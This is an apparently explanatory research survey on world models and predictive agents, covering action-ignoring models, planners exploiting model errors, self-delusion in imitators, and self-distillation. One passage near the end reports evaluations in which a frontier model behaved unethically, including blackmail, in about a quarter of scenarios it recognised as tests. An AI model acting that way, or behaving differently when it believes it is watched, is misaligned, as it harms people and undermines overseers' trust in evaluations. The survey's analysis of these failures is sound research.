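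The proof works by counting. If policy A is best in some world, then swapping the effects of the two actions in every state where A and another policy B disagree makes B best. This swap maps the worlds where A is best onto an equally large set where B is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties take up a negligible share. There are mⁿ possible policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent cares about total, discounted or average reward.

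Harwood and colleagues find that the result holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided it might start in any state. This doesn't contradict the exception for short-sighted agents, because the two results measure different things. Suppose an observer learns that pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling. She has learned something about the world, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. The bits of information come from comparing actions, and these comparisons need not limit any single probability.

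Harwood and colleagues assume an optimal agent without memory or randomness, so their figure gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure any real system. A world with 20 states and five actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used, has 1,900 independent transition probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 19). An optimal policy for one goal gives about 46 bits of information on all of them together, an average of about one fortieth of a bit each.

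A policy-relative model of the same agent also leaves out most of the world. The agent takes only one action in each state, so a forecaster needs at most 380 of the 1,900 probabilities to predict everything it will see. The other 1,520 concern actions the agent never takes. A policy-relative model is enough for one agent with one fixed goal in a stable world, but not for choosing the policy, because the 46 bits are about how those 380 probabilities compare with the rest. It is also not enough when the agent has to pursue many goals. The bets that Richens and colleagues use can repeatedly require any action in any state, so all 1,900 probabilities matter, and a forecaster who knows only the 380 may be wrong when the agent gets a new goal.

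## What happens when a model learned under one policy is used under another?

If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, its data contain no examples of what its other actions would do there. A neural network trained on those data looks like an action-conditional model because it accepts any action as an input and returns a prediction. But for the untried actions it extrapolates from other states and actions, and its output doesn't show which predictions are supported by evidence.

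A model can sometimes extrapolate beyond its data. A network trained on a robot pushing many doors may well predict what happens when the robot pushes a new one. But a model can also go wrong in states that appear thousands of times in its data, because it never learned to use the action in its predictions.

### How a model can ignore the action

Suppose a robot facing a closed door pushes it 99 times in 100 and otherwise waits. The door opens when the robot pushes and stays shut otherwise. A model that uses the action can predict perfectly, with an average logarithmic loss of zero, but a model that ignores the action and always gives the door a 99 per cent chance of opening has an average loss of only 0.056. If the robot pushed and waited equally often, the best model that ignored the action would have a loss of 0.69. If the robot always pushed, a model that ignored the action could also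 reach zero loss, so training would not favor either model. The trained model might then predict that the door will open even if the robot waits.

*AnyGoal* (2026) describes this as a degeneration of the model. The network should learn how likely each next state is after each action, but it can instead learn the average of these probabilities over the actions of the policy that gathered the data. It is then a policy-relative model, even though it still takes actions as input.

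In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model uses its action input by comparing its error when it is given the action with its error when it averages over the policy's actions. They prove that this difference can't exceed the conditional mutual information between the action and the next state, which is how much knowing the action would improve a perfect forecast. For the robot that pushes 99 times in 100, this limit is 0.056. For the robot that always pushes, it is zero, so a perfect model and a model that ignores the action get the same score.

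The theorem's score and ceiling are both measured on the same states and actions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that learns from narrow data and still generalises correctly to actions outside that data. Bateman and colleagues say that assumptions built into a model might help it generalise this way, but they claim that more data from the same narrow behaviour is unlikely to.

Models that learn from video without recorded actions have a related problem. A *latent action model* summarises the change between two consecutive frames in a short code, and a predictor then reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. Designers hope the code will represent the action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a version in which every part is linear. They wrote the policy that gathered the data as a = Πo + r, where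 Πo is the part of the action that the observation determines and r is random. They found that the predictor can work out the effects of Πo from the first frame, leaving the code to represent only r.

Suppose a model is trained on videos of a car whose driver steers back towards the middle of the lane. When the car is x metres off centre, the driver's steering moves it by −x/2 plus a small random twitch. The predictor can learn that cars drift halfway back to the centre by themselves, and the code then needs to record only the twitch. If someone sets the code to zero to see what happens when nobody steers, the predictor moves a car that is one metre off centre to half a metre, although the real car would stay at one metre. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the code contained less information about the action when the policy was more deterministic.

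### Models that predict success regardless

Bateman and colleagues tested models on a simulated task called Push-T, in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Models that learned from expert episodes tended to ignore the commanded action and predict a scene closer to success. To measure this, Bateman and colleagues gave the models action sequences from other policies, including a weak imitator of the expert and a policy that pushes the block away from its target. They then recorded what share of the pixels showing the arm's tip, and of those showing the block, each model placed correctly over 33 steps. These are the results for the weak imitator:

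| Training data | Arm's tip | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 3,000 expert episodes and 500 chosen to vary the action's effects | 0.485 | 0.403 |

A hundred times as much expert data made the model better at predicting the block but hardly changed how well it predicted the arm, which is the part that responds most directly to commands. The 500 chosen episodes greatly improved predictions of the arm. But for the policy that pushes the block away, the model with 300,000 expert episodes predicted the block best, at 0.282 compared with 0.201. In a shorter, ten-step test, the model with the 500 extra episodes predicted the imitator's arm movements only as well as the model with 300,000.

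The error can be more serious for a robot that has to keep its balance. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms with point-like feet. They trained a model on data from a single policy that had finished learning to walk, then used it to predict how the robot would move under a different policy. The model predicted stable walking at a steady speed, but in a detailed physics simulator the robot fell at once under the second policy. A policy that walks well rarely produces the states that come just before a fall, so its data contain little information about how falls happen.

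Dai and colleagues then varied the number of policies that gathered the data, keeping the total at 40,000 steps. They took these policies from different stages of the robot's training. For each dataset, they trained a model, improved a walking policy inside it, and measured the policy's normalised return in the simulator. The return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320. Since the amount of data was fixed, the improvement came from its variety.

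A smaller comparison suggests that even two versions of one policy can produce data that differ in usefulness. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained a real robot to do a version of Push-T by imitating 680 human demonstrations. They saved an early version of the policy after 46 passes through the data and a late version after 200. In their simulated tasks, late versions tended to succeed more reliably from easy starting positions but lose some ways of succeeding from hard ones. They trained two world models on the same demonstrations, plus 200 attempts by the early version for one model and 200 by the late version for the other. They then tested both models on 100 attempts by versions of the policy saved between those two.

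The model with the early version's data predicted better. Over the first four frames, its PSNR, a measure of image accuracy, was 27.9 dB, compared with 26.8 dB for the other model. Over the next four, it was 25.2 dB compared with 24.1 dB. The gap is modest and comes from comparing one model of each kind. The early version also succeeded more often on the real robot, so its data may have differed in more than variety.

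### Testing the response to an action

A model can score well on ordinary accuracy while getting the effects of actions wrong. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a test borrowed from control engineering. Start the simulator twice from the same state, with the same planned actions, but nudge one action slightly the second time. The difference between the two outcomes is the true effect of the nudge, Δ. Do the same in the model to get its predicted effect, Δ̂, and calculate

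‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

If the nudge moves a cube two centimetres further and the model predicts one centimetre, the error is 0.5. A model that ignores actions predicts no difference, so its error is exactly 1, no matter how accurately it forecasts the cube's position. Any constant bias in the forecasts cancels out.

Gaggar and colleagues took a published world model and retrained only the part that predicts how the state changes, using three datasets of 100,000 steps each. The data came from an expert policy, the same expert with random noise added to its actions, and an even sweep of the robot's workspace. On recordings of another trained policy, the expert and noisy datasets gave similar errors in predicting the state. But the noisy data made the predicted effects of nudges more accurate, by about 16 per cent when the robot was pushing a cube and about 48 per cent when it was inserting a peg.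 The even sweep gave the worst results on both measures. These are early results on two tasks, and the test needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state.

### Where the choice of data mattered less

The similar state errors in that experiment show how a change of data policy can go unnoticed. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in video models of a real robot arm. It compared models trained on six hours of human demonstrations, six hours of humans playing freely with the objects, and six hours of the robot playing by itself. On clips of successful attempts, the three models' errors on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, were 0.084, 0.086 and 0.082. On clips where the robot missed its grasp, they were 0.080, 0.071 and 0.066. Anyone who tested only on successes would have concluded that the source of the data hardly mattered. In longer predictions,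 the models trained on human data most often erred by showing the robot succeeding when it had failed.

A model can also be inaccurate without any change of policy. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three well-known designs on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging a pole upright. They ran each model forward on a recorded sequence of actions and compared its predicted internal states with those it inferred from the real observations. Models that learned from images were often far off within 30 steps, even when the agents using them earned high rewards. The recordings came from a random policy, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the test on recordings of each agent's own behaviour. The match improved in only one case and sometimes got worse. Unfamiliar test behaviour therefore can't account for most of the errors, though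 the experiment didn't vary the training data.

Two of the three designs also learn a policy and estimates of future reward, which can make up for a poor model. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts from one design and planned with its predictions alone, its rewards on the pole tasks dropped sharply when it had learned from images. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) likewise concludes that a model's prediction error overstates the harm to performance. Some errors involve details that don't affect the task, and a policy sometimes happens to take the right action based on a wrong prediction.

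### Why optimisation finds the errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to favor plans whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose a planner compares 100 unfamiliar plans, each actually worth nothing. The model's error for each plan is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so the model is right on average. But the highest of 100 such draws averages about 2.5, so the planner will choose a plan that seems to be worth about that much and get nothing. A longer search with the same model makes the overestimate larger. If the planner searches through 1,000 plans, the best will seem to be worth about 3.2. Now add a familiar plan that is worth 1, and that the model values correctly because the data contain many examples of it. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan instead.

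*RENEW* (2026) calls this *model exploitation*. A policy that learns inside a model can find transitions the model gets wrong and use them to earn returns that disappear in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats it as a case where the model and the real world rank two policies in opposite orders. It also points out that an agent learning by trial and error in the real environment would correct such mistakes. For example, a robot that overestimates what it will gain by climbing onto a chair would find out by trying it in the real environment, whereas inside the model the climb succeeds every time.

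This is also a safety problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle the robot can no longer see. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a short delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop.

Yin and colleagues saw both harmful and harmless exploitation when they improved robot policies by reinforcement learning inside their video models. In the model with human demonstrations, training became unstable as the policy exploited failures that the model didn't detect, and success on the real robot fell. In several other runs, policies learned nonsensical actions that earned high predicted rewards, but the policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the real robot never encountered the situations in which the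 policies had learned these actions. Even with their best model, long training could raise predicted success while lowering real success, so they recommend checking policies on the robot and stopping early.

Planning only a short way ahead gives errors less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests this was because the agent looked only a few steps ahead and replanned after every step. In the study by Dai and colleagues, policies trained on predictions of 100 steps, or two seconds, completed 93.6 per cent of test runs on a slippery floor, compared with 12.6 per cent for those trained on predictions of 1,000 steps. But a horizon can also be too short. Policies trained on predictions of ten steps did slightly worse than those trained on 100, completing 86.6 per cent of runs.

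### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to vary the data is to add noise to an expert's actions. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses 100 recordings for each task: 40 clean, 40 with moderate noise and 20 with twice as much. The noisy recordings show the effects of small deviations, including some that lead to failure. Failures are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot can damage itself or whatever it is holding. The recordings also contain little information about what happens under a policy that behaves quite differently from the expert.

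Fully random actions cover more and carry no information about hidden facts, such as a dog whining behind the door, but they may never reach the states that matter. Bateman and colleagues tried them in Four Rooms, a small simulated maze where they could check every state and action. Random actions gave the best data when each episode began in a random place, but did much worse when every episode began in the same place. In Push-T, adding 500 random episodes did not improve predictions of the arm. Bateman and colleagues think such data form "islands" far from the expert's behaviour, with too little in between. That would also fit Yin and colleagues' finding that the model with human play data was the worst at predicting how well robot policies would perform.

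*Action Influence Maximization*, the method that chose the 500 useful episodes, trains a policy to gather data. The reward for taking action a in state s and reaching s′ is

log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

Here β is how often the existing data contain the action in that state, and q is the probability an observer would give the action after seeing both the state and the result. If the robot at the door waits, which it does once in 100 times, and the door stays shut, the observer can be certain that it waited. The first two terms then add up to log 100, or about 4.6. If it pushes, they add up to about 0.01. These terms therefore reward the policy for rare actions with recognisable effects. The other two terms reward it for reaching states that are rarer in the data (d) than among the states the model will have to handle (ρ).

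The method needs several extra neural networks to estimate the probabilities, and retrains them after each batch of 100 episodes. Bateman and colleagues found that collecting all 500 episodes with the first set of estimates worked about as well or better on the weak imitator, so the retraining may be unnecessary. They have tested the method only in simulation. Yin and colleagues collected their data on a real arm in a less targeted way. One AI model proposed tasks such as "put the carrot in the bowl", often with odd wording, and another tried to carry them out. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision, but produced many near-duplicates. The system also needs a robot that is already fairly capable.

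An engineer who can't collect more data can keep the policy away from places where the model is unreliable. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. But the policy may then miss good behaviour that the data don't cover. Dai and colleagues measured uncertainty by training several predictors and checking how much their predictions differed. On the slippery floor, their policies completed 77.6 per cent of runs with no penalty, 93.6 per cent with a moderate one and 60.4 per cent with a penalty ten times as large.

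The most direct remedy is to run the new policy, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* compared an agent that gathered its own data as it learned with agents that learned only from parts of its records. Agents that learned only from the later, more expert part had much larger prediction errors when they acted for themselves. An agent that gathers its own data finds out where its model is wrong, but it has to act on the wrong predictions first, which for a walking robot may mean falling over. Each time the policy improves, it may reach states that the latest data don't cover, and then the engineer has to repeat the process.

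Dai and colleagues avoided repeating it by limiting how much the policy could change. They collected about 30 minutes of data for each condition from 20 policies on the real robot, including partly trained ones that were still safe to run. They then improved the original policy inside the model, using an algorithm that changes the policy only a little at each step, so the data needed to cover only similar policies. The original policy had failed in all five trials with a 15-kilogram load and all five on an oiled surface. The improved policy succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the oil.

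## What goes wrong when a predictor is used to choose its own actions?

The errors so far came from models with too little data about the actions a new policy takes. A predictor can also fail as an agent even when it fits its data perfectly. Suppose a model learns from records of an expert at work to predict both the expert's actions and the observations that follow them. An engineer can turn this model into an agent by sampling each action from its predictions. The agent carries out the action, adds it to the history, and predicts again. A language model writes text in the same way, sampling each word from its predictions and adding it to the input for the next one.

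Ortega and colleagues showed that such an agent can go wrong if the expert knew something the records leave out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error that occurs even when the records are complete.

### The stock trader

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, perhaps because she has private data. She buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so she always makes a profit. Rises and falls are equally likely. The records include her trades and profits, but not what she knew.

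A model that fits these records perfectly gives "buy" and "sell" a probability of one half each, and gives profit a probability of one after either. These forecasts are correct for the trader. If the model trades in her place, it samples "buy" or "sell" at random and still predicts a profit with certainty. But the share rises only half the time, so the model profits only half the time.

To see where the error comes from, let s be the direction in which the price is about to move. The model's forecast after action a is

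P(profit | a) = Σₛ P(profit | s, a) × P(s | a)

When the trader buys, the probability of a rise is one, because she buys only before a rise. When the model buys, its coin flip has no connection with the price, so the probability of a rise is still one half. Treating the action as an intervention means replacing P(s | a) with P(s):

P(profit | do(buy)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. To avoid it, they condition on observations but treat the agent's own actions as interventions. The agent can then learn from the effects of its actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence.

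More records of the same trader would not help, because she never buys before a fall. An engineer also can't work out the second formula from her trades and profits alone. Suppose she has no private data but trades so heavily that her purchases push the price up and her sales push it down. Her records would look the same, but anyone who traded on that scale would profit every time, and the model's forecast would be right. To choose between the two formulas, the engineer has to know whether the price movement caused the trade or resulted from it.

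### Losing and growing more confident

Whether a few losses correct the model depends on how strongly it treats its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator is given all these probabilities, but not which machine is best.

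Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the loss should count against machine 3. But if the imitator treats its own play as the expert's, the choice of machine 3 is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best. The odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any other given machine, therefore double despite the loss. If the imitator treats the play as an intervention, the odds fall to a third of what they were.

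The imitator that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong machine in two of three published runs of 20 plays each. In one of these runs, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines early on, and by the end of all three of its runs it was mostly playing the best one.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Under some settings, the imitator that learned only from recordings eventually matched the expert. Under others, it picked a machine at random and kept playing it, so it was right one time in five. A small change in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could change which outcome occurred. Imitating a more error-prone expert was often safer, which makes sense because that expert's choices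 are weaker evidence, so the imitator draws a weaker false conclusion from its own. Engineers had already seen driving programs get stuck in the same way, repeating their last steering or braking action.

The problem disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew. If the model's observations included the trader's private data, the trade would add no information about that data, and the model would predict its own profits correctly.

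### Letting the model find out

One way to train an imitator without this error is to keep the expert available during training. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the agent predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action and carries it out. The expert then reveals the action she would have taken, and the training penalises the agent more the less probability it gave that action. Because the history now contains the agent's own actions, the agent learns that they carry no information about what the expert knows. Recordings of the expert aren't enough, because they don't show what she would have done after the agent's mistakes.

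Douglas and colleagues do without the expert. They let the model act, record what happens, and retrain it on the results. The coin-flipping trader loses money on half of all purchases, so a model that fits those records predicts a profit with probability one half. This works only if the outcomes come from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining confirms a language model's delusions if the model's own text simply goes back into its training data.

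Douglas and colleagues tried the method on a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five vary. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that are wrong. A small transformer can learn the first ten digits but has no information about the last five. When it flips some of the last five switches, it predicts that the lock will open, because in the training data the lock opened whenever an expert finished flipping them.

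The experiment measures delusion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the model's predictions of success and the correct probabilities. Retraining the model on its own games reduced this divergence from 1.3863 to 0.1773, but its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play had an accuracy of 0.05 per cent. So nearly all the skill came from the experts' games, and the model's own games mainly corrected its predictions.

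### The three-card game

The second error can occur without hidden information. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability one half, whatever follows. A sequence that starts with a diamond and includes a heart always loses.

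A model learns from players who choose every card at random. To make it play well, an engineer conditions it on winning, so it plays each card with the probability that a *winning* random player would have played it. Random players who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a winner started with a diamond is

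(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore starts with a heart two times in three. But if it starts with a diamond, it plays diamonds for the rest of the game, because every winner who started that way did so. It is then certain to win, while the players in the data had only a one in four chance after a first diamond. The model uses their chance of winning to choose its own first move, even though it plays much better than they do. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. An agent with this flaw tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, because most of the players it learned from would have made a mistake along the way.

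Suppose the engineer now collects the model's own games, keeps the wins, and retrains the model on those. In these games a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so the probability of starting with a diamond becomes

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
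| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The model conditioned on winning is less likely than a random player to make the best opening move, although it wins far more often.

### Does retraining always find the best policy?

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy, provided the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, in which the agent sees the state and either succeeds or fails at the end.

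The proof works backwards from the last step. There, each retraining multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of success and then rescales, so after k rounds

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(success | a)ᵏ

An action that succeeds even slightly more often than another will eventually replace it. Once the last choice has settled, the chances of success at the step before it settle too, so the same argument applies to each earlier step in turn. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so the starting policy has to give every action some probability.

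The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that fits the data exactly, and a single goal. Some methods instead train a model to pursue many goals, and label each attempt with the outcome it reached. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeatedly retraining a model this way finds optimal policies if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is nearly deterministic, the retraining gets close to optimal under some further conditions. In other environments, a tiny change to the environment can change the results sharply.

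Chance can keep the model from learning the best action. Suppose button A turns on a green lamp nine times in ten and a blue lamp otherwise, and button B does the reverse. The model gets equally many requests for each colour and presses the two buttons equally often overall, so 90 per cent of the attempts that end in green used button A. It therefore learns to press A with probability 0.9 when someone asks for green, and further retraining doesn't change this. It gets green 82 per cent of the time on these requests, whereas always pressing A would get green 90 per cent of the time.

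Training a language model on its own successes is now a common way to improve it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that two popular methods that look different have the same target: the model's distribution of answers conditioned on success. One samples answers from the model and fine-tunes it on those that pass a check. The other uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and approaches the target as the penalty shrinks.

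*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that an idealised version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm of the second type, converges to a success rate above the original model's. The penalty can keep that rate well below 100 per cent. With a penalty weight of one, Mroueh's formula gives a final rate of about 68 per cent for a model that starts at 20 per cent. The original model must also succeed some of the time, because the algorithm works by amplifying existing successes.

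### Noughts and crosses

To test retraining on a real network, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score as first player rose from 0.7125 to 0.8225 after the first retraining and to 0.8325 after the second.

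The measure of incoherence is how much the model's action probabilities change when it is conditioned on winning, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the first player it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63, so the model didn't become more coherent even though it played better. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. Even in the card game, the measure for the first card rises from 0.057 for the random players to 0.059 for the model conditioned on winning, and only later falls towards zero. But so far the experiment supports only the claim about performance, not the explanation, because the better scores might have come just from more practice against this opponent. Both this experiment and the padlock are early results from small models on invented tasks.

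### A model's own words as evidence

Later work has looked for similar errors in full-scale language models. Douglas and colleagues had suggested a possible example. A model that can't identify a paper's author might output "Maxwell" as a guess and then continue as if the name were correct, because in its training documents, whoever wrote the name usually knew who the author was.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked at 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in the middle of real conversations. In 104 of them, another language model judged that an error, such as a bug or an invented fact, had carried over from an earlier reply. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers, all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was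 largely to be expected, since the new text no longer contained the errors. GPT-5.2 had not written the earlier replies, which came from the original conversations, but it still treated them as its own. In one case it apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. The researchers asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got the hundredth turn wrong, even though the researchers scored each turn only on whether the model updated its last total correctly. Larger models also showed this effect. It resembles predictor-policy incoherence more than self-delusion, because a record full of mistakes is evidence of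 a careless writer, whose work most likely continues with more mistakes.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have optimized these models to succeed instead of to produce a likely continuation, as Douglas and colleagues would predict. Or earlier turns may influence the models less because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the input. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, so the second explanation can't be dismissed.

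A model that reasons before acting can still be swayed by its own text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added one sentence, in the model's voice, saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more.

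### When the teacher has seen the answer

Self-distillation, a recent training method, again uses a better-informed expert. Two copies of a model work on the same problem, but one, the teacher, is also given the solution. The other copy learns to imitate the teacher.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model with seven billion parameters write 800 correct answers to mathematics problems without help, and another 800 correct answers with the solution in view. They then trained one copy of the model on each set. On a 2024 competition test, the original model scored 54.8, the copy trained on unaided answers 51.0, and the copy trained on aided answers 20.2. The aided answers rarely included words such as "wait" or "maybe", so the second copy learned to write as confidently as if it could see the solution.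 The aided answers were also about a sixth as long, which may account for part of the drop.

In a common version of the method, the student writes an attempt and the teacher scores every word. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the student can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over all possible hidden solutions, so more training can't remove the remaining error. They also interrupted attempts by a small model and let student and teacher finish them. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the student recovered 37 per cent of the time and the teacher 77 per cent. When it had ended correctly, the figures were 95 and 99 per cent. On failed attempts, much of the teacher's advice therefore depends on the solution hidden from the student.

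Hossain and colleagues therefore trained mostly on attempts that had reached the right answer. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at three model sizes, while the usual method's gain shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. These differences are small, and Robert and Qader (2026) point out in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that such competitions have only about thirty questions, so one answer can move a single run's score by more than three points. Hossain and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging twelve attempts per question over three competitions.

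Robert and Qader describe the main failure of self-distillation as collapse, in which the model gradually loses variety in its reasoning. Collapse can violate one of the conditions for the convergence theorem, because a solution method whose probability has dropped to zero will never appear among the model's successes.

### Are language models self-predictors?

A model that has trained on its own behaviour should be better at predicting itself. The 2026 essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* goes further, arguing that a language model's agency consists entirely of prediction. On this view, a language model has no utility function and simply finds the most coherent continuation of its situation and produces it.

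The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it. For example, if I believe I will pick up a glass of water, I pick it up. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" is not, because it doesn't depend on what I do.

The essay's main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, yet it still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated. It did so more readily when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspected a trap. The essay attributes this to blackmail being the natural continuation of a story that seemed to be about blackmail. That is plausible, but a model that wanted to please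 its testers might behave the same way if it thought a puzzle called for the unethical move and a trap did not.

The definition of an action fits a model that samples from its own predictions, because the model does whatever it samples. But its predictions about the consequences can be wrong. The stock-trading model predicts "I will make a profit" with certainty, and the profit depends on its trade, so profit is its goal by the essay's definition, even though it trades by flipping a coin. That definition is meant for accurate predictors, and this model isn't one until it has data on the results of its own trades.

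Accuracy alone doesn't produce goals either. The card-playing model starts with a diamond one time in three. If we retrain it on *all* its games instead of only the wins, it will still do so, and will now predict its own play and results perfectly. A model that always started with a heart could predict itself just as well. The first model moves towards diamonds when somebody discards the losing games before retraining. That selection acts as a reward, so the claim that there is no reward, "just prediction all the way down", describes at most how a trained model runs, not how it came to prefer one action to another.

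It is also hard to check a model's predictions about itself by asking it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a guessing game in which a language model writes that it has thought of a number, and later reveals it. If the conversation before the reveal is the same in every run, the model's internal state is the same too, so the model can't have already picked different numbers in runs that end differently. It picks the number when it samples its answer. Likewise, when a model states what it is going to do, it may be making the choice then rather than reporting one it had already made.

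The essay acknowledges that its theory has no full mathematical model yet. Its definition of a goal leaves out long-term aims that seem unlikely at first, such as a child's hope of winning an Olympic medal. The essay also leaves open what to do when the parts of a predictor must predict one another, so that each forecast depends on the others.

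## Which future policy should a planner assume for itself?

In the three-card game, the model conditioned on winning undervalued its best opening because its estimate was based on how random players would have continued. Any agent that compares actions by their long-run results has to assume something about its own later actions, because the value of a first step depends on them.

Reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for each of the two usual assumptions. The *on-policy value* of an action a after history h is the expected reward from taking a now and following a given policy π from then on:

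Qπ(h, a) = Σₒ μ(o | h, a) × [r + γVπ(hao)]

Here r is the reward in the observation o, and hao is the history h extended by a and o. The discount factor γ, between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. Vπ is the expected reward from that point on if π chooses every action. The *optimal value*, Q\*, has the same formula with V\* in place of Vπ, where V\* is the expected reward if the agent chooses the best action at every later step. The optimal value of an action is never lower than its on-policy value, but the two values can rank actions differently.

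### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a standard case in which the rankings differ. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The result is worth 10 if she accepts and writes the review, 5 if she declines and a less suitable reviewer writes it, and 0 if she accepts but never writes it. Nothing would stop her from writing it, but she knows that, given her habits, there is only a 10 per cent chance she will if she accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 example by Holly Smith, in which a professor must decide whether to comment on a student's paper. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the book review version in 1986.

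Accepting has an optimal value of 10 and an on-policy value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Declining is worth 5 on either measure, so she should accept if she goes by optimal value and decline if she goes by on-policy value.

*Possibilists* say she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions available to her over her life. *Actualists* say she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. In the usual version of the case, she would not write the review if she accepted. With a 10 per cent chance that she would, an actualist would naturally compare the expected values of accepting and declining.

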